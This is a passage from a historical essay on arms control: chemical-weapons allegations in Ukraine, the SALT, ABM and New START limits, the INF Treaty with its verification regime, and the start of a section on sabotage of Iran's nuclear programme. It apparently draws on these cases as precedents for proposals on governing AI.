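In Ukraine the main allegation concerns tear gas, which police may use but armies may not. According to Western intelligence findings mentioned in Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot agent*, Russian troops use it to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of trenches and then shoot them. The United States and Britain have also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent. In May 2024 the OPCW considered the allegations "insufficiently substantiated", as Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* reported. That autumn two laboratories confirmed tear gas in samples from a trench.

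Ukraine published its own investigation of that attack in November 2026. It linked the grenade to Russian forces, partly through a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). By its own count, Ukraine has recorded about 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care, but the investigation covers only one attack. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop.

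### What threats still do

Members of the ban can no longer rely on the threat of retaliation in kind. The declared stockpiles have been destroyed, and any member that answered gas with gas would break the treaty. Most members probably don't need a threat to keep them from using gas, since it is awkward to use against troops with masks and modern armies have more accurate ways to kill. By the standard Downs and colleagues propose, the treaty required the United States and Russia to spend a great deal of money but give up little military advantage, because they had largely stopped wanting the weapons they destroyed.

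Threats still matter against a government that wants to use gas, but they now involve other weapons or economic penalties. The United States bombed Syria in April 2017 after a sarin attack, and again a year later with Britain and France. Reported chemical attacks became much rarer after the second round, although Assad was also winning his war by then and had less need of them. Western governments have used sanctions against Russia, but these have not stopped its reported use of tear gas. Joe Biden said in March 2022 that NATO would respond if Russia used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and Russia is not known to have used nerve agents on the battlefield there. Outsiders cannot tell whether his warning had anything to do with that.

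Penalizing an attack also requires knowing who carried it out. The Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats* quotes a British defence official as saying in October 2026 that better identification of attackers would "strengthen deterrence". The OPCW has named perpetrators in Syria. It has also confirmed the chemical in the grenade from the Ukrainian trench and vouched for Ukraine's procedures, but as of late November it had not itself said who dropped the grenade.

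## American and Soviet strategic arms: limits that rested on deterrence and expired

From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic nuclear arms, the long-range missiles and bombers that could reach the other's homeland. They never attempted to eliminate these arms, whereas the chemical weapons ban required its members to destroy the weapons they had threatened one another with. Each country kept more than enough to destroy the other, and they accepted the limits largely because both could still retaliate. The last of the limits expired in February 2026.

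### After Cuba

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. To avoid the delay, Khrushchev had Moscow radio broadcast his decision to withdraw the missiles. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between the capitals. It solved a coordination problem, since neither side gains if an urgent message from the other arrives late. The hotline needed no inspectors or penalties, and both governments have kept it and upgraded it several times, including in years when they could agree on little else.

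A ban on nuclear tests was harder, because a state that tested in secret might learn something useful. Fallout revealed explosions in the air, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies. Early in 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept. Neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. Khrushchev also believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it, but Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to accept the idea and took the demand for seven as a trick.

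In August the two governments, with Britain, settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect explosions without inspecting each other's territory. The United States and the Soviet Union then kept testing underground for more than a quarter of a century. The treaty reduced fallout, but it was shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues because neither side had to stop developing warheads.

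### A treaty to keep both sides vulnerable

By about 1970 each superpower could expect to destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. This mutual vulnerability made limits easier to accept, because a few hidden missiles would not change the outcome of a war. With the other original payoffs unchanged in the earlier model of restraint, cutting the reward for undetected cheating from 5 to 3.2 raises the longest tolerable detection lag from six periods to twenty-two.

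A good missile defence could weaken this deterrence. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. The remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker, so neither side attacks. Now suppose one side builds a nationwide defence that can shoot down 100 missiles. It would be almost useless against a full attack of 1,000, but it might stop the 100 left after a surprise attack. The other side would therefore see the defence as preparation for striking first, and its obvious response would be to build more missiles (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017).

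Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart and could have no more than 100 interceptors each. A later protocol cut the limit to one site per country. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a big radar inland could also help to guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so the other side could spot an illegal one before it could support a national defence.

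According to the narrative in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the treaty left each country's retaliatory missiles able to get through the other's defenses. It had no end date, but either party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

### Counting launchers

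On the same day, the two leaders signed the Interim Agreement, which froze offensive missile launchers for five years. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes the agreement as a "holding action" to allow time for a fuller treaty. Neither side could start building fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. Each could add submarine launchers up to a ceiling, but only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers.

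| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers in 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers in 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |

The agreement left the Soviet Union with a lead of almost 650 launchers. American officials accepted this because the lead was growing and they had no plans to catch up. The American *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), which survive in an unofficial copy, argued that the agreement would freeze a lead that would otherwise grow, since Soviet yards were building eight or nine missile submarines a year. The notes conceded that the Soviets might not have planned to add more land-based launchers. The United States also had more warheads and more long-range bombers, and the agreement restricted neither.

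In a statement that NTI reprints, the American delegation warned that the United States would have grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty if no fuller agreement on offensive arms followed within five years. None did, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another quarter of a century.

Each party used satellites to count the other's launchers, and no inspectors visited, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. The agreement put in writing the mutual tolerance of spy satellites that Fearon describes. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Sidney Graybeal, a former American official who had handled compliance, explained why the talks had dealt with launchers. He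 said that American planners had switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers around 1966 because launchers were easier to monitor from a distance. He thought that better intelligence had made the agreements possible.

But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and both countries were working on missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a separate target. The agreement left multiple warheads unrestricted, and warhead numbers kept rising while launcher numbers stayed the same. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* largely blames the lack of restrictions on a delay in opening the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), from autumn 1968 to late 1969, after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. During the delay, the United States successfully tested multiple warheads, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The delay may not deserve all the blame, since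 many American officials did not want to trade away a lead.

Multiple warheads also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fired everything would destroy only half of the other side's missiles and have none left. With three per missile, it could attack all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333. Each side could still retaliate from submarines, which were much harder to find than silos.

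### Restraint without a treaty in force

The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977 without a successor. A newspaper report from that May in New Zealand's Papers Past archive predicted that the negotiators would miss the deadline. They were still arguing over terms, and the Soviet side complained that American proposals changed earlier understandings in America's favour, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In September each government announced that it would keep observing the limits after they expired, while the talks continued.

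Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to put it aside, and it never came into force. Each government still said in 1980 that it would observe the treaty as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, made a similar promise in 1982. He renewed that promise in June 1985, although by then he had accused the Soviet Union of violations in two successive years (Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*). He abandoned the limits in 1986.

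The limits had survived for nine years with no treaty in force, mostly because keeping them required little sacrifice. As Downs and colleagues pointed out, SALT II left room for large increases in weapons. Each side could also watch the other by satellite and stop complying as soon as the other did. The United States had another reason to keep to the limits: the Soviet Union had more missile production under way and could have expanded faster.

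### Complaints in private

The ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met privately in Geneva to discuss possible violations. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw the radar of a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, the SA-5, apparently tracking ballistic missiles in flight. This could have been a first step towards an illegal missile defence. Soviet officials denied it, but the activity stopped soon after the Americans complained. In 1976 the Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 old launchers but finished only ten on time. Its officials admitted this before the Americans could raise it. The Soviet Union completed the work by June and kept new submarines from starting sea trials until then.

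The Soviets also complained about shelters that American crews put over missile silos while working on them. These prefabricated covers measured about 2,700 square feet and hid the work from Soviet satellites. The Americans insisted that the covers were there to keep out the weather, but reduced their size by nearly half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

Graybeal and his successor, Robert Buchheim, both told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy had helped, since each side could ask about odd behaviour without newspapers announcing a violation. Both had run the American side of the commission, and the Senate was deciding on SALT II at the time, so they had reason to present the commission's record favourably. The disputes they described were also fairly easy to settle, because neither side had to give up a weapon it badly wanted.

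The dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was harder to resolve. In 1983 American satellites spotted the huge radar under construction, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration called it a violation, and American officials later refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the radar was dismantled. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it plainly broke the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it.

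The satellites found the radar early enough, well before it could operate, and one radar was far from a national defence. But correcting the violation took six years and a new leadership in Moscow. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout, which was probably the better choice because leaving would have freed the Soviet Union to build the defence that the treaty was preventing. The National Institute for Public Policy would cite the decision to stay as reluctance to confront a violator, and that criticism has some merit.

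### Inspectors at the missile bases

Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspectors on Soviet soil in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which made it possible to verify deeper strategic cuts. He and George H. W. Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991. Each side had around 10,000 warheads, and the treaty limited each to 6,000 under its counting rules, carried on 1,600 missiles and bombers. To account for missiles with multiple warheads, the rules assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. Each side could carry out about a dozen kinds of inspection, and the two sides exchanged detailed data on their forces and recordings of signals from missile tests. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty came into force in 1994, but Russia and the United States met its limits by the end of 2001.

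Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to eighteen inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts kept covered to hide their design. This comes close to meeting both requirements in Coe and Vaynman's model. The inspectors learned the number they needed but little that would help an attacker, because satellites had located the silos long before and the inspections didn't reveal where submarines were at sea.

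### How the limits came apart

The ABM Treaty ended through its withdrawal clause, not because of a violation. George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left six months later. Within days, crews broke ground in Alaska on a missile-defence site that the treaty had prohibited (Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). Bush wanted protection against small attacks by states such as North Korea. Russia called the withdrawal "a mistake" but said it did not feel threatened, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, that he said would get past American defences. The treaty's supporters had predicted that kind of response, though it was slow to come and Russia may have wanted some of the weapons anyway.

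New START weakened in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's caps. He said he could not let Americans inspect nuclear sites while NATO countries were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

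Russia also halted the required data exchanges, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). As in 1977, both sides kept to numerical limits without a working agreement. But warheads are much harder to count by satellite than silos are. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but it could not be sure.

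The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year if the United States did the same, which would have repeated the arrangement of 1977. Donald Trump rejected the offer and called instead for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Tandon, *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends*, 2026). The next day the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that both governments saw the need to start talks quickly. Asked about a reported plan to observe the limits informally for six months, he said that any extension would have to be formal (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026).

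The main American objection was that the treaty left out China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was no longer appropriate. Tandon cites an estimate that China has at least 600 warheads and has added about 100 a year since 2023. Fox News reports that the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each, and that China is forecast to have about 1,000 by 2030. China refuses to negotiate reductions with two countries that have so many more. Its refusal is hard to overcome because equal limits would either permit a large Chinese build-up or require very deep American and Russian cuts, while unequal limits would require China to accept inferiority in writing.

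### What remained in late 2026

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a joint declaration, they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin acknowledged that it would not force anyone to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials would keep in touch at working level.

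In 2022 the same three countries, with Britain and France, had endorsed the sentence about nuclear war and gone further by naming a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) makes this comparison and calls the Shenzhen text "useful but woefully insufficient". The association campaigns for disarmament, so its disappointment is to be expected, but its factual account matches the news reports. As of December the United States was not negotiating nuclear limits with Russia or China, and no treaty capped the strategic forces of any of the three. American and Russian commanders did have a channel for high-level talks again, which their governments had agreed to restore on the day New START expired.

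### Did the rivals learn to cooperate?

Joseph Nye argued in 1987 that American and Soviet leaders had learned from crises and near-accidents, and that their shared knowledge had produced a patchwork of partial regimes. He thought these regimes were stronger at preventing accidents and the spread of nuclear weapons than at limiting the size of arsenals. In 1992, Emanuel Adler traced the central ideas to a group of American scientists and strategists, including Schelling. They worked out the case for stable deterrence around 1960, persuaded their government, and passed the ideas to Soviet scientists at private conferences.

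Missile defence is the best example for this view. In June 1967, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, urged the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin to limit missile defences. Kosygin was indignant because he thought defending one's people was plainly moral. Five years later, his government agreed to such limits by signing the ABM Treaty.

John Maurer, in a 2022 history of the Nixon negotiations, and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, in a 2020 book on the later Cold War, see the agreements as a continuation of the arms competition. The Soviets had reason to fear American missile-defence technology regardless of what they had learned about stability, and Nixon was giving up a system that the Senate had come within one vote of blocking in 1969. In this reading, American officials used the agreements to stop the Soviet build-up in numbers, where the United States was losing, and shifted the competition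 to accuracy and multiple warheads, where it led. Green adds that American officials never fully accepted mutual vulnerability and kept funding better ways to find Soviet submarines and mobile missiles.

The *Special SALT BriefNotes* stress freezing Soviet numbers and protecting an American advantage in weapons. This supports Maurer less than it seems to, because officials who had to win over sceptics would have stressed American gains whatever their real motives.

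The way the limits ended is stronger evidence. If leaders had concluded that limits made them safer, they should have tried to keep them when circumstances changed. The United States left the ABM Treaty when Russia was too weak to retaliate quickly, and it let New START lapse when China's growth made a two-party limit seem like a disadvantage. Both decisions fit Maurer and Green's account better than Adler's. The outcome is also fairly consistent with Nye's view that the regime was weakest on arsenal size. The hotline has lasted, and so has the knowledge of how to count warheads without exposing their design, although nobody is currently using that knowledge.

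On strategic arms, the two countries had a long truce with some of the rules and institutions of a lasting regime. Deterrence made the limits tolerable and supplied the penalty for breaking them, and it still operates now that the limits have ended, so it was never a temporary measure. Better verification would not have saved either of the main treaties, because the United States lawfully withdrew from one and turned down an offer to prolong the limits of the other. The deepest cuts came after the Cold War, when Moscow had less use for the weapons and less money to maintain them.

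## Intermediate-range missiles: weapons deployed in order to be traded away

In December 1979 NATO announced that it would put 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe and, in the same document, offered to negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union. This is the clearest historical case of governments announcing a threat together with an offer to withdraw it. Eight years later the superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required them to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The strategic arms treaties, by contrast, had only capped or reduced the weapons they covered. The INF ban lasted until 2019.

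### The SS-20 and NATO's reply

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 missile in 1976. It carried three warheads, could hit targets almost anywhere in Western Europe, and was hard to find because it moved on a large truck. The missiles it replaced had one warhead each and took hours to prepare for launch. The strategic arms talks did not cover the SS-20 because it could not reach most of the United States. Soviet planners could see it as an overdue replacement, and they aimed part of the force at China. West European governments noticed that NATO had nothing similar on land, and they doubted that an American president would risk American cities to avenge theirs.

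NATO's foreign and defence ministers agreed in Brussels on 12 December 1979 to respond by deploying 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, all with single warheads, starting in 1983. Time's *NATO* describes a six-hour session at which the West Germans grew openly impatient with the Dutch and the Belgians.

In its communiqué, NATO (1979) called the commitment to deploy "the foundation for the pursuit of serious negotiations". The ministers undertook to examine NATO's needs in the light of the results, which fell short of a promise to cancel the missiles if the talks succeeded. They also said that the alliance needed the missiles for its own defence. NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers in Brussels* (1979), a one-paragraph summary, states more directly that the talks aimed "to obviate the need for such deployments". Officials who half want to carry out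 a threat can easily make it credible, but they find it harder to assure the target that concessions will stop them.

*Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) finds that the decision was meant to unify the alliance but also contributed to the collapse of détente. This is another example of the security dilemma, since each side was responding to something the other regarded as defensive.

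### Zero, or seventy-five each

Talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. Ronald Reagan had just proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. The idea was popular in Europe, but it required the Soviet Union to scrap hundreds of working missiles in exchange for the United States giving up missiles it had not yet deployed. Many diplomats suspected that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the proposal, had chosen it because he expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow did, and demanded that any limit take account of British and French nuclear weapons.

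In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the Jura mountains and worked out a compromise that neither government had authorised. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. Each American launcher would hold four cruise missiles, for a total of 300 warheads, and each Soviet launcher would hold one SS-20, for a total of 225 warheads. The Soviet Union could keep another 90 SS-20s in Asia. It would have removed about two-thirds of its SS-20s facing Europe and dropped its demand about British and French weapons. In return, the United States would have given up the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, whereas a cruise missile took hours.

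Pentagon officials objected to giving up a fast missile while the Soviet Union kept its own, and Reagan agreed. Moscow also rejected the formula. Both governments had a reason to wait, much as Fearon's model of bargaining would predict. The Americans expected better terms once the missiles were in place, and the Soviets hoped that European voters would stop the deployment without Soviet concessions.

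That hope was reasonable. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, and well over a million marched across Western Europe in October 1983. The protests pushed NATO governments to keep negotiating, but also made their threat to deploy the missiles less credible. But in March 1983 West German voters had kept Helmut Kohl, who supported the missiles, in office. The first cruise missiles reached Britain on 14 November 1983. The West German parliament approved deployment on 22 November, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

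The Soviet Union then moved more missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Four years after the Brussels decision, both sides had more missiles in Europe and were not negotiating.

### How dangerous was Able Archer?

The wait also carried a risk of war. From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staff held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to practise procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations were already very bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Soviet intelligence was running Project RYaN, which looked for preparations for a surprise attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow had feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

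The Nation's *Standing on the Brink*, a review of a book by Taylor Downing, puts the danger that month higher than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones 2008) also describes a dangerous nuclear confrontation that the public knew nothing about. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020) disagrees, finding that Project RYaN was nowhere near operational at the time and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly.

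According to American documents released in 2021, after Miles's article, Soviet commanders put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert during the exercise and began arming them with nuclear bombs. This complicates his account, but it falls well short of a decision to attack, and nobody has produced a record of Soviet leaders considering one. Miles is probably right that war was not imminent. But Washington did not understand until months later that the exercise might have frightened anyone. During the exercise, Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, saw signs of unusual Soviet activity and, working from incomplete information, advised against raising the American alert in response.

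The first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany within weeks. If a similar misunderstanding had occurred after that, Soviet leaders would have had about ten minutes to decide whether an attack was real. The missile's speed made it valuable in the bargaining but dangerous to keep while the bargaining dragged on.

### The 1987 treaty

The two governments agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power that March. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan agreed in outline to remove the missiles from Europe and each keep 100 warheads elsewhere. But Gorbachev would not sign without limits on Reagan's planned missile defences in space. He dropped that condition on 28 February 1987. The Americans presented a draft treaty within days, and by July the Soviet side had accepted data exchange and on-site inspection in principle, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.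 That month Gorbachev also gave up the 100 warheads in Asia. In August Kohl promised to scrap West Germany's own 72 older Pershings, which removed one of the last obstacles.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It gave their countries three years from its entry into force, in June 1988, to destroy the missiles and their launchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that the ban covered both conventional and nuclear missiles, but not those launched from ships or aircraft. The treaty also prohibited producing or flight-testing the banned missiles.

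Each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with site diagrams, and updated it every six months. Inspectors then checked the list on site, watched the weapons being destroyed, and confirmed that bases had closed. They could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first and ten by the end.

The fifth kind of inspection was permanent. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a legal long-range missile with a very similar first stage, so up to thirty American inspectors lived at Votkinsk and checked every departing vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20. They could take X-ray images of missiles inside their canisters. Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, in the same way.

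Crews burned, crushed, blew up or launched the ballistic missiles and sawed the cruise missiles in half. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* counts 2,692 destroyed missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, or more than two Soviet missiles for every American one. Each side could remove and keep its warheads.

### Why zero is easier to check

When a treaty limits the number of missiles, inspectors have to count them. Suppose a treaty allows 200 mobile missiles and a country secretly keeps 220. An inspector who finds one of the extra 20 can't tell that it is illegal, because it could be one of the permitted 200. To prove a violation, the inspectors would have to find 201 missiles at about the same time, or tag all the legal ones.

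Under a ban, finding a single missile proves a violation. If each look by a satellite or an inspector has a 5 percent chance of finding one of 20 hidden missiles, then 45 looks give a 90 percent chance of exposing the violation (1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90). A ban also removes the legal activity that could disguise a violation. Crews can't openly train with the missile, factories can't make spare parts for it, and nobody can test whether it still works.

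The worldwide ban also made intrusive inspections less necessary. The Americans had at first wanted to search suspicious sites anywhere. After Gorbachev agreed to give up the missiles in Asia, they settled for inspections of listed sites, partly because they did not want Soviet inspectors in secret American facilities. Here the security requirement in Coe and Vaynman's model limited what the Americans would accept.

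### Did the missiles produce the treaty?

Many Western politicians concluded that deployment had forced the Soviet Union to give way. *NATO's double-track decision*, published by ENRS, a European network for historical remembrance, goes further and dates the beginning of the end of Soviet superpower status to the Brussels meeting. If these accounts are right, the case is a model for anyone who wants to build leverage first and trade it later, including supporters of a proposal to threaten AI "throttling" to win a deal.

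The strongest evidence for this view is the treaty, which gave Reagan the elimination of intermediate-range missiles he had proposed in 1981, and more. Gorbachev later compared the Pershing II to a pistol held to his country's head. By 1987 NATO had deployed more than 400 of the 572 planned missiles, so the Soviet Union got the removal of deployed weapons in exchange for giving up its own.

The timing fits less well. The American missiles were already arriving under Gorbachev's predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who responded by walking out of talks and deploying more missiles. Gorbachev also conceded more than NATO's threat can easily explain. He included the SS-23, a missile that his own generals said fell below the treaty's range limit, and he stopped insisting on compensation for British and French weapons.

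Archival records support this account. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), drawing on documents from both governments, reports that the Soviet side made most of the boldest proposals in 1987, which called for more intrusive inspections and deeper cuts. Politburo records show that Gorbachev was willing to go further than the Americans expected or could match (History News Network, *Records show Gorbachev was willing to go much further than the Americans*). Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, link the treaty to his January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons. All three accounts come from the National Security Archive, where both historians work, so they are not independent of one another. Savranskaya and Blanton also stress that Soviet and NATO planners kept reacting to each other, so the two explanations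 overlap.

Deployment probably shaped the terms of the trade, and Gorbachev's change of policy explains why the trade happened in 1987 and why inspectors could enter Soviet factories. Nobody can know whether he would have scrapped the SS-20s without getting anything in return. He might have, since he announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops in 1988. But the ministers who met in Brussels in 1979 could not have planned on a Soviet leader like him.

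The missiles had also gained supporters in the West. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's military commander, opposed giving them up, and Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger publicly criticised the terms. They had come to value the missiles as a link between Europe and the United States, whatever the Soviet Union did with its own. Reagan overruled such objections, but a president less keen on disarmament might have kept the missiles.

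### A violation and an outsider

Inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty had specified (U.S. State Department, *Fact Sheet*, 2001). After that, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence.

Russia had meanwhile begun work on a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty let a country test a ship-launched missile to any range from a fixed launcher on land. According to American intelligence officials, Russia used this rule to develop a missile that the treaty banned, testing the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to more than 500 kilometres and then from a truck to less than 500. The test flights began around 2008. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. Russia denied any violation and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres.

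More years of inspections would probably not have helped. The inspectors had visited listed sites and watched the gate at Votkinsk, but another company, in Yekaterinburg, made the 9M729. American intelligence found the missile without them, but the United States responded slowly. It first sanctioned the manufacturer in December 2017, when Russia had already begun to deploy the missile.

By then the United States had another reason to leave. China had never joined the treaty, and in 2017 the American commander in the Pacific, Harry Harris, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate it if China were a member. Donald Trump cited both Russia and China when he announced the withdrawal in October 2018, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. Putin had complained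 in 2007 that other countries were acquiring missiles that Russia could not have. Both governments probably valued the ban less as their neighbours and rivals armed, much as China's growth later undermined New START.

### New missiles, and no offer to trade them

Putin promised in 2019 not to deploy the formerly banned missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that the United States and its allies rejected this offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2020 Putin proposed mutual inspections. Americans could check Kaliningrad for the 9M729, and Russians could check American missile-defence sites in Poland and Romania, but the inspections never took place. Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. By then it may have had five battalions of the 9M729, and it was mass-producing the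 Oreshnik, a ballistic missile that can carry several warheads.

Russia has fired the Oreshnik at Ukraine at least three times, without nuclear warheads. In September 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that a brigade equipped with the missile was in Belarus (the Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*). Lewis (2025) and two colleagues had already used commercial satellite images to identify a likely base there (*Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*).

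The United States has concentrated on Asia. Its Typhon launcher, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles up to 1,000 miles, has been in the Philippines since 2024. The army sent one to Japan in 2025 and again in 2026. In October it moved that launcher to Okinawa for storage, with no official end date. Military Times' *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China* (2026) describes such weapons as largely a response to China's missile arsenal, which suggests China mattered at least as much as the 9M729 in the decision to leave the treaty.

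The United States dropped a plan to send a missile battalion to Germany in 2026. *Pentagon cancels planned deployment of long-range missile unit to Germany* (Slayton, 2026) traces the cancellation to a memo of 1 May. *US likely to cancel missile deal with Germany* (Şimşek, 2026) summarises a Politico report that American officials feared Russian retaliation and worried that the war with Iran, still under way in June, had run down their missile stocks. Trump had also quarrelled publicly with the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. None of these accounts mentions a Russian concession in return.

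Merz announced in July that Germany would buy Tomahawks and Typhon launchers of its own, which he said would close a gap in its defences (Military Times' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026)). He did not present them as something to trade. The first are not due until 2031, according to internal documents cited in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026).

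## Iran's nuclear programme: sabotage and sanctions before and after a deal

Iran's opponents carried out their threats, unlike NATO, which never had to fire the missiles it traded away in 1987. Since the 2000s the United States and Israel have used sabotage, sanctions and eventually bombs against Iran's nuclear programme. For much of that time American diplomats were also trying to negotiate limits on it. They reached an agreement in 2015, but the United States left it three years later. The people who proposed MAIM have compared it with the action against Iran, which is the closest precedent for using sabotage to buy time for a settlement.

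### A reactor in Iraq

Israel first tried this approach against Iraq. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France and that Israel thought would make plutonium for bombs. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* points out that the raid succeeded by Israel's own justification, because it destroyed the reactor and any weapons work that depended on it. Iraq still had no bomb when an American-led coalition fought it ten years later. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during that war, thanked the general who had commanded the Israeli air force in 1981 for making the job easier.

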